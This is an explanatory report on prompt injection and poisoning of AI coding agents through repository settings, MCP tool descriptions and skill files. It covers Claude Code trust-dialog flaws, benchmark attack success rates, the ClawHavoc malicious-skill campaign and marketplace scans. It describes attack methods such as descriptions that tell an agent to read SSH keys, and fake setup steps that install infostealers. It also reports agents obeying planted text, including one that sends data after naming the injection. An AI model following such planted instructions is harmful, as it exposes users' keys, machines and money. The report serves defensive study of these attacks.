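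Settings files can do harm more directly, because the application acts on them without involving the model. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) tested what an attacker could do through the settings that Claude Code reads from a repository. When a user opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. The researchers, from the security firm Check Point, found three flaws in how the application handled that question.

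The first involved hooks. Claude Code ran the repository's hooks without further notice after the user agreed to trust the project, although the dialog had suggested it would ask before executing anything. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a clearer warning.

The second flaw, listed as CVE-2025-59536 in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, was more serious because the commands ran before the user had agreed to anything. A repository can list MCP servers for Claude Code to start, and starting one means running a command. Claude Code was supposed to get the user's approval first, but the repository's settings file could approve the servers on the user's behalf. In the researchers' test, the command opened a calculator before the user had answered the trust dialog. The same method gave them remote control of the machine.

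Check Point reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September. Claude Code now starts a project's MCP servers only after the user approves them, whatever the repository's settings contain. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), the official record, rates the severity at 8.7 out of 10 and lists every version before 1.0.111 as affected. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to get someone to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation in an assessment added to the record on the day of publication.

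The third flaw exposed the user's API key, which Claude Code sends to Anthropic with each request. A repository's settings could redirect those requests to another server, and Claude Code sent the first ones before the user had answered the trust dialog. An attacker with the key could also open files that the user's colleagues had stored in a shared workspace. Anthropic fixed this in December 2025 by blocking all requests until the user agrees. MITRE (2025) lists a related flaw, fixed in version 1.0.39, that let project code run through plugins for Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, before the trust dialog.

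These were ordinary programming errors that Anthropic could fix with an update, unlike prompt injection. The fixes make the application wait for the user's consent, so they don't protect someone who agrees to trust a hostile repository. That consent also loads any skills in the project's `.claude/skills` folder, including ones with commands that run before the model reads them.

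## How often do agents obey planted instructions?

Many of the attacks described so far come from demonstrations that showed an agent misbehaving but did not measure how often it resisted. Measured success rates vary widely. In a July 2026 test, planted instructions succeeded in 0.4% of scored runs with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and in 49.7% with Amazon's Nova Pro. Other studies report rates as high as 73%, 84% and 96%. The rates differ partly because of the models and partly because the studies defined success differently.

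### How a test arrives at its number

A test combines a harmless user request, a poisoned definition containing a planted instruction, and a rule for deciding whether the agent followed that instruction. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) bases its tests on 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. In one example, the user asks the agent to create a file. A poisoned tool is presented as a security check, and its description includes an instruction to read the user's SSH key before any file operation. The researchers put that description in the system prompt alongside the legitimate ones, send the request and examine the tool calls the agent generates. They count the attack as successful if a call opens the key.

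A tool call generated by an agent is weaker evidence of a successful attack than a stolen key. In MCP Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues checked the workspace after each attack, for example to see whether sensitive data had changed. For the July 2026 test, described in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) hid a secret in a file and set up a server to record any request that reached it. Other researchers accept an agent's announcement that it is about to act as sufficient evidence. In *GreyZone*, a benchmark for security-testing services, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's claim to have disclosed something does not establish a leak. They want evidence that the information reached someone who should not have it.

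The July 2026 result depends heavily on this choice. Shaikh and Montaruli counted 2,113 successes in 9,215 scored runs (22.9%), but could verify that the secret reached their server in only 255 runs (2.8%). The lower figure probably understates the danger, because in 1,067 of the successes the agent called one of the attacker's own tools. In this test, those tools only recorded the call, but a real attacker's tool could have forwarded whatever the call contained.

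An agent's attack success rate also depends on which runs are counted. Suppose an agent obeys the planted text in 30 of 100 runs, behaves properly in 50, and crashes or produces garbled output in 20. Its attack success rate is 30% if all runs count and 37.5% if only the 80 valid ones do. Wang and colleagues divide by valid outputs and Zhang and colleagues by all attack attempts, so an agent that often makes faulty tool calls looks safer in Zhang and colleagues' study.

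Shaikh and Montaruli exclude runs that ended in errors from their success rates. For Claude Fable 5, they scored 465 of 540 runs, and the attack succeeded in two. In most of the other 75, the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model produced anything. A blocked request leaks nothing, so it would be strange to count it as a successful attack, but doing so would raise the rate from 0.4% to 13.5%. When a rate is this low, the excluded runs can affect it more than the scored ones.

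Some runs count toward the total without testing the model. Shaikh and Montaruli used twelve frameworks for connecting a model to its tools. One of them, Pydantic AI, rejects a server whose tool names duplicate existing ones. They scored the 250 affected runs as resisted, although no model had read the planted text. Zhou and colleagues warn that a failed delivery or a timeout does not show that an agent resisted.

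### Poisoned tool descriptions and the models of 2025

Wang and colleagues tested 20 agents built on 16 models, four of which were run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced most of them. The most vulnerable, OpenAI's o1-mini, obeyed the planted instructions in 72.8% of valid runs. The average was 36.5%, but few agents were close to it, with eight above 50% and seven below 20%.

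The agents hardly ever refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the agent had usually followed the user's request and ignored the planted text. In 18.9% of failures, it called the poisoned tool itself, which did not count as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues think safety training did not prevent these attacks because it targets harmful content, whereas the attacks led agents to make ordinary calls to legitimate tools.

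Attacks that changed one detail of a tool call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, in 46.7% of cases. Attacks that used a supposed background rule to make the agent call a different tool succeeded in 26.7%.

Tests that use a fixed set of attacks can understate how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Li and colleagues took 548 cases from MCPTox and had a language model rewrite the poisoned descriptions over several rounds, using feedback from a test agent. They then tried the rewritten descriptions on 12 agents. The attack success rate rose from 59.5% to 82.9% for o1-mini and from 44.8% to 78.4% for DeepSeek-V3, but it barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

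Their highest rate, 84.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo, is somewhat doubtful. When they reran the original descriptions on that model, they measured 48.2%, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported between 1.2% and 6.8% for the same type of attack. The two studies' rates for ten other agents are within seven points of each other, so the set-up for GPT-3.5-turbo probably differed.

Zhang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 40.35% across ten models of the same period, with DeepSeek-V3.1 the most vulnerable at 60.94%. That average covers 12 kinds of attack, many of which put the planted text in a tool's reply, but when the instructions were only in a tool's description, the average was 20.21%.

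### Why rates for web pages and files do not carry over

An agent reads an injected web page or document in a tool's reply, after the call, and a model that resists planted text there may still obey it in a description. Zhang and colleagues tested both on the same models:

| Model | Instructions in a tool's description | Reply posing as the user | Reply posing as an error | Planted text in retrieved material |
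|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.89% | 46.89% | 65.90% | 40.00% |
| GPT-5 | 48.85% | 0.33% | 1.31% | 30.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.36% | 65.57% | 85.25% | 75.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.62% | 91.80% | 64.92% | 40.00% |
| Average of all ten models | 20.21% | 45.69% | 39.21% | 20.00% |

GPT-5 followed instructions in tool descriptions about half the time, but almost never followed those in tool replies that posed as the user. GPT-4o-mini followed instructions in these replies more often than those in descriptions. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 to be more wary of tool replies than of descriptions, but the benchmark can't show the cause.

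Wang and colleagues found a similar gap when they took planted instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark in which the attack arrives in a tool's result, and put them in tool descriptions instead. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on obeyed 0.1% of them, compared with 41.8% of the attacks written for MCPTox. The researchers suggest that a tool's result stands out because it is the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many. The borrowed instructions also did not specify when the agent should act on them.

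A developer's figure for injected web pages, whether high or low, therefore can't stand in for a rate on poisoned definitions.

### Poisoned skills

The 96% figure comes from Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. They took 471 shell commands from a public library of known attack techniques and had six language models each write a harmless-sounding description for every command, producing 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a required preparation step. The researchers put the file in a project folder and asked a coding agent to build a simple web app there. By their count, the attack succeeded in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs on Gemini CLI (with gemini-3-flash) and 71.6% to 74.0% on Qwen Code (with qwen3-coder-plus).

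These percentages count runs in which the agent either ran the command or said it would. A separate check confirmed that the command had run in only one of 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the test's 120-second limit and restrictive sandbox, which usually ended a run before the command could finish. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how many agents would otherwise have carried out the command. An agent that says it will run a command can still decide against it after reading the code. In one run, Qwen Code noted that the file required the step, looked at the script, found it suspicious and decided not to run it.

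The researchers had three language models judge each transcript and took the majority verdict. For Qwen Code, one judge rated 94.8% of runs as successes and another 22.4%, and overall the three agreed no more often than chance. One of the researchers then labelled a sample of transcripts without seeing the votes and got an estimate of 70.9%, close to the majority's 71.6%. The figures are therefore reasonably reliable for declared intent, but they don't measure how often agents caused damage.

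Yang and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on the risk, because an attacker could use more elaborate deception. But their request to the agent may have raised the rates, because it told the agent to read all the files, find out which skills were available and execute the necessary steps. Those instructions make a step labelled as required hard to skip. Agents explicitly recognized the attack in only 1.99% of runs, and most failed attacks failed because the agent overlooked the step or never committed to it.

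*Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, a blog post on the security of Codex plugins, repeats the percentages as exploitation rates without the caveat about intent. It also quotes a rate of 86.3% from SkillHarm, another study of poisoned skills, but does not explain how that study scored success.

It is also hard to decide whether an agent was wrong to obey an instruction in a skill. *Skill-Inject* (2026) pairs planted instructions with real tasks across 23 skills. In 76 of the pairs, no agent should ever carry out the instruction. In the other 126, the instruction could be legitimate or harmful depending on the context, as with a backup step like the one in pptx_skill. The benchmark also varies how much the attacker controls, from a single line in the skill's text to an added script and, in the strongest version, the skill's description as well.

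For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) generated malicious skills automatically, loaded each one into a real coding agent in a sandbox, and kept those whose harmful behavior occurred. Of the skills with malicious code, 94.5% passed, compared with 75.8% of those that relied on planted instructions. The system learned from its failures, so these percentages measure how often an attacker with a test agent ends up with a working skill, rather than the usual attack success rate.

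### Tests on newer models

Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models on 45 attack scenarios, in 26 of which the planted text was in a tool's description. For those 26 the success rate was 27.2%, somewhat above the overall 22.9%. The models differed far more than that:

| Model | Attack success rate, all 45 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
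| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The rates in the table also cover attacks through other channels, such as tool replies, so they only roughly indicate how each model handles a poisoned description. GPT-5.5 worked with only eight of the twelve frameworks, which makes its rate harder to compare with the rest.

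Some newer models recognize the attack. Claude Opus 4.8 obeyed in 8 of 530 scored runs, and in 223 (about 42%) it refused and cited the poisoned description. No model in MCPTox refused in even 3% of runs. But in four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway.

When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the whole experiment, the overall rate changed by 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of individual runs had the same outcome. Most successful attacks therefore worked a second time. This matters for models with low rates, because an attacker can try many attacks in private and publish only one that works. The average over all 45 scenarios is the success rate of an attacker who picks a scenario at random.

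The scenarios also come from published techniques, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that some models may have been trained on similar attacks. They gave every model the same attacks instead of refining them against each one as Li and colleagues did. New or refined attacks could therefore succeed more often than the rates in the table. Those rates cover the models as providers served them from 22 to 24 July 2026, not later releases.

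*COPEX* (October 2026) tests 25 types of attack on nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. The attacks include intercepted network traffic and flaws in client software as well as poisoned descriptions, so an average over all of them would not show how often agents obey instructions planted in definitions either.

### Are more capable models easier to hijack?

Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are often more vulnerable, because they are better at following instructions and using tools, and Zhang and colleagues agree. The clearest support comes from MCPTox, in which Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3 models of four sizes with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at all four sizes.

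The evidence on model size is weaker. With reasoning on, the rate was 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 27.1% for the 14-billion, 58.5% for the 32-billion and 50.6% for the 235-billion. Wang and colleagues point to the rise from the smallest model to the 32-billion one, but the rate did not rise steadily with size. It fell between the 8-billion and 14-billion models, and again between the 32-billion and 235-billion models.

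In MCP Security Bench, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the most user tasks while under attack (86.37%) and was also the easiest to hijack. Llama 3.1 8B completed 34.10% and was the hardest to hijack, with attacks succeeding 19.74% of the time. GPT-5 was the exception, completing almost as many tasks as DeepSeek-V3.1 with a below-average attack success rate of 37.17%.

This pattern arises partly because the attacker's task also requires the agent to use tools, so a model that can't manage them fails the attacker as well as the user. A weak model's low rate may therefore reflect incompetence rather than resistance. DeepSeek-R1 obeyed 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% of the time in the July 2026 test, possibly because it had trouble using tools in the newer test. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often the agents completed their tasks without an attack, so their data can't show whether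 this was the reason.

Shaikh and Montaruli's results show that newer models are not necessarily easier to hijack. Anthropic's three newest models in the test all had hijack rates below 2%, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, from the previous generation, had rates of 12.5% and 14.5%. But the rate doubled from Mistral Large 2 to Mistral Large 3. The researchers infer that a developer's safety training matters more than a model's size or age, although they could not observe that training and mention other possible causes, such as how models handle long contexts. Claude Opus 4.8's refusals support their view, because it cited the poisoned description as its reason, which a model that merely failed at using tools would not have done.

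## Which attacks through shared definitions have been found in use?

Researchers staged most of the attacks described so far, but criminals have used shared definitions in attacks too. The best-documented case began on ClawHub in late January 2026, when a few accounts uploaded hundreds of skills whose setup instructions led to password-stealing programs. The security firm Koi (2026) named the campaign ClawHavoc.

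### How the ClawHavoc skills worked

Koi researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. They found 341 malicious ones and attributed 335 to a single campaign because the tactics were nearly identical. Koi published its report in the agent's voice, but Yomtov validated each finding himself. Others found the same skills within days. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), its team spotted the first malicious skill within minutes, and many of the harmful commands were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md.

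The skills were advertised as tools that OpenClaw users might want. Koi counted 111 for cryptocurrency wallets, 57 for summarizing or downloading YouTube videos, 34 for betting on the prediction market Polymarket, and 17 for Google's office programs. Others were advertised as software updaters or had names that misspelled "clawhub". Many came with 500 to 700 lines of professional-looking documentation.

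The documentation's prerequisites section stated that the skill would not work until the user installed a helper program. Windows users were to download an archive and run the program inside. Mac users were to copy a command from a web page and paste it into Terminal, the application for typing commands. The command fetched a script from the attackers' server, and the script downloaded and started another program. The skill itself could therefore look clean. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a fake Yahoo Finance skill that contained almost no code and that no antivirus engine flagged.

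On Macs, the program was an information stealer, malware that collects private data and sends it to its operator. Koi identified it as Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. This malware family steals saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys, Telegram sessions, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program could record keystrokes.

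The security firm Trend Micro ran the Mac version in its laboratory. The program collected the user's login password, the Apple keychain (where macOS stores passwords and private keys), Apple Notes, and documents from three common folders, then uploaded them in a compressed file. It did not take the settings files in which people often keep their access keys for AI services, although agent users are especially likely to have them.

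Researchers disagree about whether the attackers were trying to fool the person or the agent. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security firm Antiy, concludes that the documentation deceived people into installing the malware themselves, without OpenClaw downloading anything. Trend Micro sees the agent as an intermediary. It studied 39 skills that overlap heavily with Koi's list, and in its tests OpenClaw visited the web page named in the skill and read the installation instructions. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent identified the trick and stopped. With GPT-4o, it either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to install it. Trend Micro does not report how many times it ran the tests.

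Even when the agent followed the instructions, the theft depended on the user's actions. The macOS security check rejected the program, and if the user went ahead anyway, a fake dialog asked for the computer's password. A last prompt requested permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager, which some OpenClaw users might already have granted.

Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), at the security firm Snyk, put more emphasis on attacks that target the agent in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*. Their scanner flagged prompt injection in 91% of the 76 malicious skills they had confirmed by hand. But they define prompt injection as hidden or deceptive instructions outside the skill's stated purpose, which can include a fake setup step written for a human reader. The 91% figure therefore doesn't show how many of the skills were meant to hijack an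 agent, or how many could.

### Why the published counts differ

Within about two weeks, five teams published counts ranging from 76 to 1,184. The counts differ mostly because the teams looked at different times and counted different things.

| Published in February 2026 | Counter | Malicious skills | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 of 2,857 | Skills then on ClawHub; every name counts separately |
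| 2 February | VirusTotal | 314 | Skills from a single account |
| 3 February | OpenSourceMalware | 386 | Skills from seven accounts; renamed copies count separately |
| 5 February | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 76 of 3,984 | Skills confirmed by hand; new versions don't count again, but renamed copies do |
| 5 February | Antiy | 1,184 | Packages that had ever been on ClawHub, from 12 accounts |
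| 16 February | Koi | 824 of over 10,700 | Koi's continued scan as the marketplace grew |

The figure of 76 is the lowest because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. Antiy's figure is the highest, above even Koi's later one, probably because Antiy worked from ClawHub's historical archive, which still held skills the marketplace had removed. Antiy may also have counted several versions of the same skill. It reports 677 packages from the busiest account, hightower6eu, for which OpenSourceMalware had listed 354 skills two days earlier. Adding the six figures would count many skills several times.

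The campaign consisted largely of renamed copies, and all the counts treat each copy as a separate skill. OpenSourceMalware found 28 copies of one updating tool that differed only in a random ending to the name, and sorted most of hightower6eu's uploads into 13 templates. In Antiy's count, two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages (90%). The totals therefore measure how much the attackers uploaded, and are a poor guide to the number of attackers or distinct attacks.

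Later papers have sometimes combined these figures incorrectly. In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) cite the networking company Cisco for the claim that the campaign planted over 800 skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub. But Koi found its 824 among more than 10,700 skills, which is less than 8%. The 20% figure may come from dividing the later count by an earlier, smaller marketplace total.

### The fake "clawhub" skill

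One skill, called "clawhub", was disguised as ClawHub's own command-line tool for installing and publishing skills. Its description advertised faster publishing through caching and compression. Luca Beurer-Kellner, who had demonstrated tool poisoning with the adding tool the year before, found it on 2 February. By then the site showed 7,743 downloads, according to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*. The hundreds of skills from hightower6eu had almost 7,000 downloads in total.

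ClawHub removed the skill on 3 February. Later that day, another Snyk engineer found that the attacker had republished it as "clawdhub1". The new copy had nearly 100 installations when Snyk issued its warning the next day.

The fake tool used the same kind of setup step as the rest of ClawHavoc, and its Mac version contacted the same server. The name "clawhub" is also on Koi's list, so this skill is probably one of the 341 already counted.

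The same server appears in an attack that involved no malicious skill. Help Net Security's *Fake troubleshooting tip on ClawHub leads to infostealer infection* (2026) describes comments that someone left under popular, legitimate skills later in February. The comments looked like troubleshooting advice but contained a command that installed Atomic. They deceived only people, and nothing in the skills' files would have revealed the attack.

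### Skills that needed no setup step

A few of the skills from this period contained working malicious code, so the attack didn't depend on the user or the model installing anything further. Koi found two Polymarket tools that did search the market, but each search also ran a hidden command that gave the attacker control of the computer. Another skill, rankaj, offered weather reports but also sent OpenClaw's settings file, which can hold keys for paid AI services, to an outside address. VirusTotal (2026) examined a different weather skill that tried to change the computer's configuration so that the skill's author could log in remotely, which would have worked only on a machine that accepted remote logins.

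Clear cases of harm done only through instructions to the agent are rarer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list two skills from one author that made the agent insert unwanted characters into everything it wrote and included text meant to persuade it to abandon its safety rules. They found no further malicious action in either skill, and it's unclear what the skills' author gained.

### What remained after screening began

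ClawHub responded to the campaign by having VirusTotal scan every published skill, as The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, then reviewed the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that users could still download.

| Skill | Its purpose | Source of the harm |
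|---|---|---|
| ai-tradingview-assistant-for-macos | Installing an information stealer on Macs | Fake setup step |
| tradingview-ai-indicator-assistant | Installing the same stealer | Fake setup step |
| omnicogg | Installing Atomic on Macs | Command in the skill's documentation |
| money-radar | Earning referral fees for its publisher | Instructions to the agent |
| letssendit | Collecting agents' cryptocurrency for a token scheme | Instructions to the agent |

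The first two posed as assistants for users of TradingView, a website for following financial markets. One account published both on 17 May. They used the ClawHavoc method, but with a new server and a different stealer. Unit 42 writes that the agent had to run the command on the setup page. But the page also explained which keys to press to open Terminal, which only a human needs to know, so the attacker may have hoped that either the agent or the user would run the command.

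Omnicogg supposedly connected an agent to services such as Reddit and Spotify, and its author had built it to get past automated scanners. According to *Anatomy of a Deception* by JFrog, another security firm, it had more than 5,000 downloads in less than three weeks. JFrog exposed it in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

The money-radar skill offered to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It installed no malware, but its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and to always use the referral links in that list. Many honest comparison sites also earn referral fees, but money-radar's users received the links as the agent's own advice, and the publisher could change the list at any time without changing the skill.

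Letssendit had agents pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet to join the launch of a new token. The operator would buy the token at its lowest price before distributing any to the agents. Outsiders might then mistake the agents' activity for real demand and buy, letting the operator sell at a profit. The operator exploited the agents' ability to spend money and didn't need to steal passwords. Unit 42 explains how the scheme could cheat later buyers but doesn't report how much money anyone put in or lost.

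OpenClaw banned the publishers and deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. The finding shows that malicious skills remained available after screening began, but not how common they were, because Unit 42 does not state how many skills it examined.

### Downloads are not victims

Koi, Snyk, Trend Micro and Unit 42 do not report how many computers were infected or describe any individual victim. They found malicious skills on offer, recorded downloads, and observed what the malware did on their own test machines. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still online on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total, but an unknown number of those downloads could have caused no harm. For a download to lead to theft, a person or agent had to reach the setup step and carry it out, and on a Mac the user then had to dismiss warnings and enter a password. Researchers did not have access to the attackers'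 server, which would have held the record of what was stolen.

The download counts are also unreliable. While OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless test skill and, as he told The Stack, used a flaw in the site to raise its count to over 4,000. Developers in seven countries then downloaded it. In March, researchers at the security company Silverfort found another such flaw, which ClawHub fixed within a day of their report. The counts for ClawHavoc predate that fix, and its operators had a clear incentive to inflate them.

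Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* also shows how a false download count can lead to real use. It describes a test skill for managing Outlook email, whose hidden code sent the researchers only the user's name and network domain. After they inflated its download count to the top of its category, the skill ran about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. When they asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks, it chose theirs and cited the high score. One user can account for many runs, but runs are better evidence of use than downloads because each one sent a message to the researchers' server. The test proves that a criminal could have reached many computers this way, but it doesn't show that any criminal did.

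News reports often fail to distinguish downloads from victims. For example, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, cites 1.7 million downloads of one family of cloned skills under a headline about victims.

The security firm AIR Security provided better evidence of victims in November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), an attacker had been publishing fake "improved" versions of popular coding-agent skills since July. Each included a program that installed a Windows trojan when someone installed or used the skill, so the harm came from code. One was still listed on skills.sh with passing results from three security audits.

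AIR Security found the malicious files in 487 public repositories. Of these, 413 were forks (copies of other repositories made on GitHub), which don't show that anyone ran the program. But 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had put the files there using a stolen GitHub token. At least one account was therefore compromised, although the 20 repositories could belong to far fewer than 20 people, and the attacker could have stolen the token without using a skill.

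## What have scans of marketplaces found?

In a scan, researchers collect thousands of shared definitions, run software over them and count what it flags. Investigators usually uncovered the attacks on ClawHub and elsewhere differently, by recognizing a particular campaign. The scans' headline results for skills range from 0.16% to 36.82%, largely because some scans counted weaknesses and others counted attacks.

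A vulnerable skill has a weakness that could harm its user, whatever its author intended. For example, an author might carelessly leave an access key in SKILL.md. A malicious skill is designed to do harm. Liu and colleagues found one called math-calculator that contained a reverse shell, a connection that gives someone else control of the user's computer. Software can detect suspicious code but often can't determine why it is there.

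Yi Liu was first author of the two main academic studies. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for all kinds of weaknesses. Liu and a second team then searched a larger collection for deliberate attacks. Snyk (2026) published a scan in February, and VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) followed in October. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) covers a scan by the security company ESET, and Infosecurity Magazine covers one by another company, Ox Security. Earlier, Hasan and colleagues (2025) studied MCP servers, and Shen and colleagues (2025) studied custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure and share.

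| Date | Scan | Number scanned | Method | What counted as a finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Hasan and colleagues | About 1,900 MCP servers | Automated analysis | Vulnerabilities and tool poisoning | 7.2% vulnerable, 5.5% with tool poisoning |
| 2025 | Shen and colleagues | 755,297 custom GPTs | Survey of OpenAI's GPT Store | Policy violations | 2,051 (0.27%) |
| December 2025 | Liu and colleagues | 31,132 skills | Pattern matching and language models | Any of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% |
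| January 2026 | Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills | Pattern matching, sandbox test, manual review | Harmful behavior that looked intentional | 157 (0.16%) |
| February 2026 | Snyk | 3,984 skills | Rules and language models, with some manual review | Any security flaw | 36.82% with any flaw, 13.4% with a critical one, 76 confirmed malicious |
| March to May 2026 | ESET, in Help Net Security | Nearly 900,000 skills | ESET's own analysis | Suspicious or malicious skills | Over 25,000 suspicious, over 3,000 malicious |
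| July to October 2026 | Ox Security, in Infosecurity Magazine | 542,207 software components | Tracking of suspicious components | Techniques in the flagged components | Prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of flagged MCP servers and 26% of flagged skills |
| October 2026 | VirusTotal | 35,878 skills | Analysis of submitted skills | Hidden instructions in malicious skills | Some malicious skills hide instructions from reviewers |

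The dates for the two studies by Liu's teams show when the teams collected the skills. Holzbauer and colleagues studied 238,180 skills and found that scanners often disagree about the same skill, so small differences between rows mean little.

### Weaknesses in a quarter of skills

In December 2025, two months after the skill format appeared, Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They removed duplicates, very short files and skills that were not in English. They also dropped 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared. Some of those may have been malicious skills that a platform had already taken down, in which case the remaining 31,132 would make the marketplaces look safer than they were.

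The researchers first ran two automated tools on each skill. One searched the text for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads the settings where programs often keep access keys, or a command that downloads and runs a script. The other, an open-source package of classifiers, looked for signs of manipulation and hidden text. Together they marked 12,847 skills, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each of these in full to judge whether the suspicious pattern was a real risk. After this review, 8,126 skills remained flagged, or 26.1% of all those scanned.

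Almost half of these, or 12.8% of all skills, had only low-severity problems. A typical one is an unpinned dependency, where the skill uses an outside library without naming a version and so would accept a later version that someone had tampered with. Another 8.1% had a medium-severity problem at worst, such as sending data to an outside address, which could be an attack or an ordinary feature. The remaining 5.2% (1,619 skills) had a high-severity problem, such as disguised code or credential collection.

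According to the study's abstract, that 5.2% strongly suggests malicious intent, but the researchers assigned severity to each pattern in advance, not to each skill after reading it. When they examined the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in only 23. The others might have been attacks with a plausible excuse, or legitimate backup tools that sent files to the wrong place. The share of clearly malicious skills is probably lower among the other high-severity skills, since these 87 were the riskiest.

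Skills for security testing were especially hard to judge. The system flagged 67.4% of them, but these skills have to look for exposed passwords and sensitive files to do their job. The researchers reviewed 60 of the flagged ones and concluded that 68.3% behaved as legitimate tools would.

By this count, 209 skills (0.7%) contained prompt injection. One was a code-review assistant with 312 GitHub stars. Hidden text in its SKILL.md directed the agent to approve any code that carried a certain comment and to send parts of the conversation to an outside address. Liu and colleagues think the count is low partly because such skills are rare and partly because manipulation in ordinary language is hard to detect.

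The overall 26.1% holds up fairly well as a measure of risky patterns. On 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, the system caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones, a recall of 82.5%, and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137, a false-positive rate of 5.8%. A standard correction takes both kinds of error into account:

corrected share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

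Here that is (0.261 − 0.058) ÷ (0.825 − 0.058), or about 26.5%. The missed skills and false alarms almost cancel out. The researchers found that the language model's verdicts changed somewhat between runs and with the wording of its instructions, so they put the true figure between 23% and 30%.

### The 36% in Snyk's headline

In February 2026, Snyk reported that 1,467 of the 3,984 skills it scanned (36.82%) had at least one security flaw of any kind. The scanner flagged prompt injection in 2.6% of the skills on ClawHub, and the researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. These results don't match the article's headline, which put prompt injection at 36% of skills and malicious payloads at 1,467.

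Many of the other flaws are features that an honest author might want. The most common finding on ClawHub, in 17.7% of skills, was fetching material from third parties, such as web pages or social media posts. An attacker could plant instructions in that material without the skill's author doing anything wrong. Direct access to money, which a trading assistant needs, appeared in 8.7%. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, their paper on the scan, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues describe these categories as risk exposure rather than evidence of intent.

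They reserve the critical level for three categories that they regard as signs of an active attack:

| Critical finding | Share of ClawHub skills | Share of the 76 confirmed malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2.6% | 91% |
| Malicious code | 5.3% | 100% |
| Suspicious download | 10.9% | 100% |

The total is 534 skills, or 13.4%, which is less than the sum of the rows because one skill can appear in several. It is about seven times the number confirmed as malicious. The difference includes both false alarms and malicious skills that nobody had time to check, and the published figures do not show how many there are of each.

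Snyk, which sells security software and offers this scanner for free, considers the scanner's critical findings reliable. In its test, the scanner reported critical findings for 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and for none of the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had found the malicious skills by checking skills the scanner flagged, so the test set could not include any malicious skills the scanner had missed entirely.

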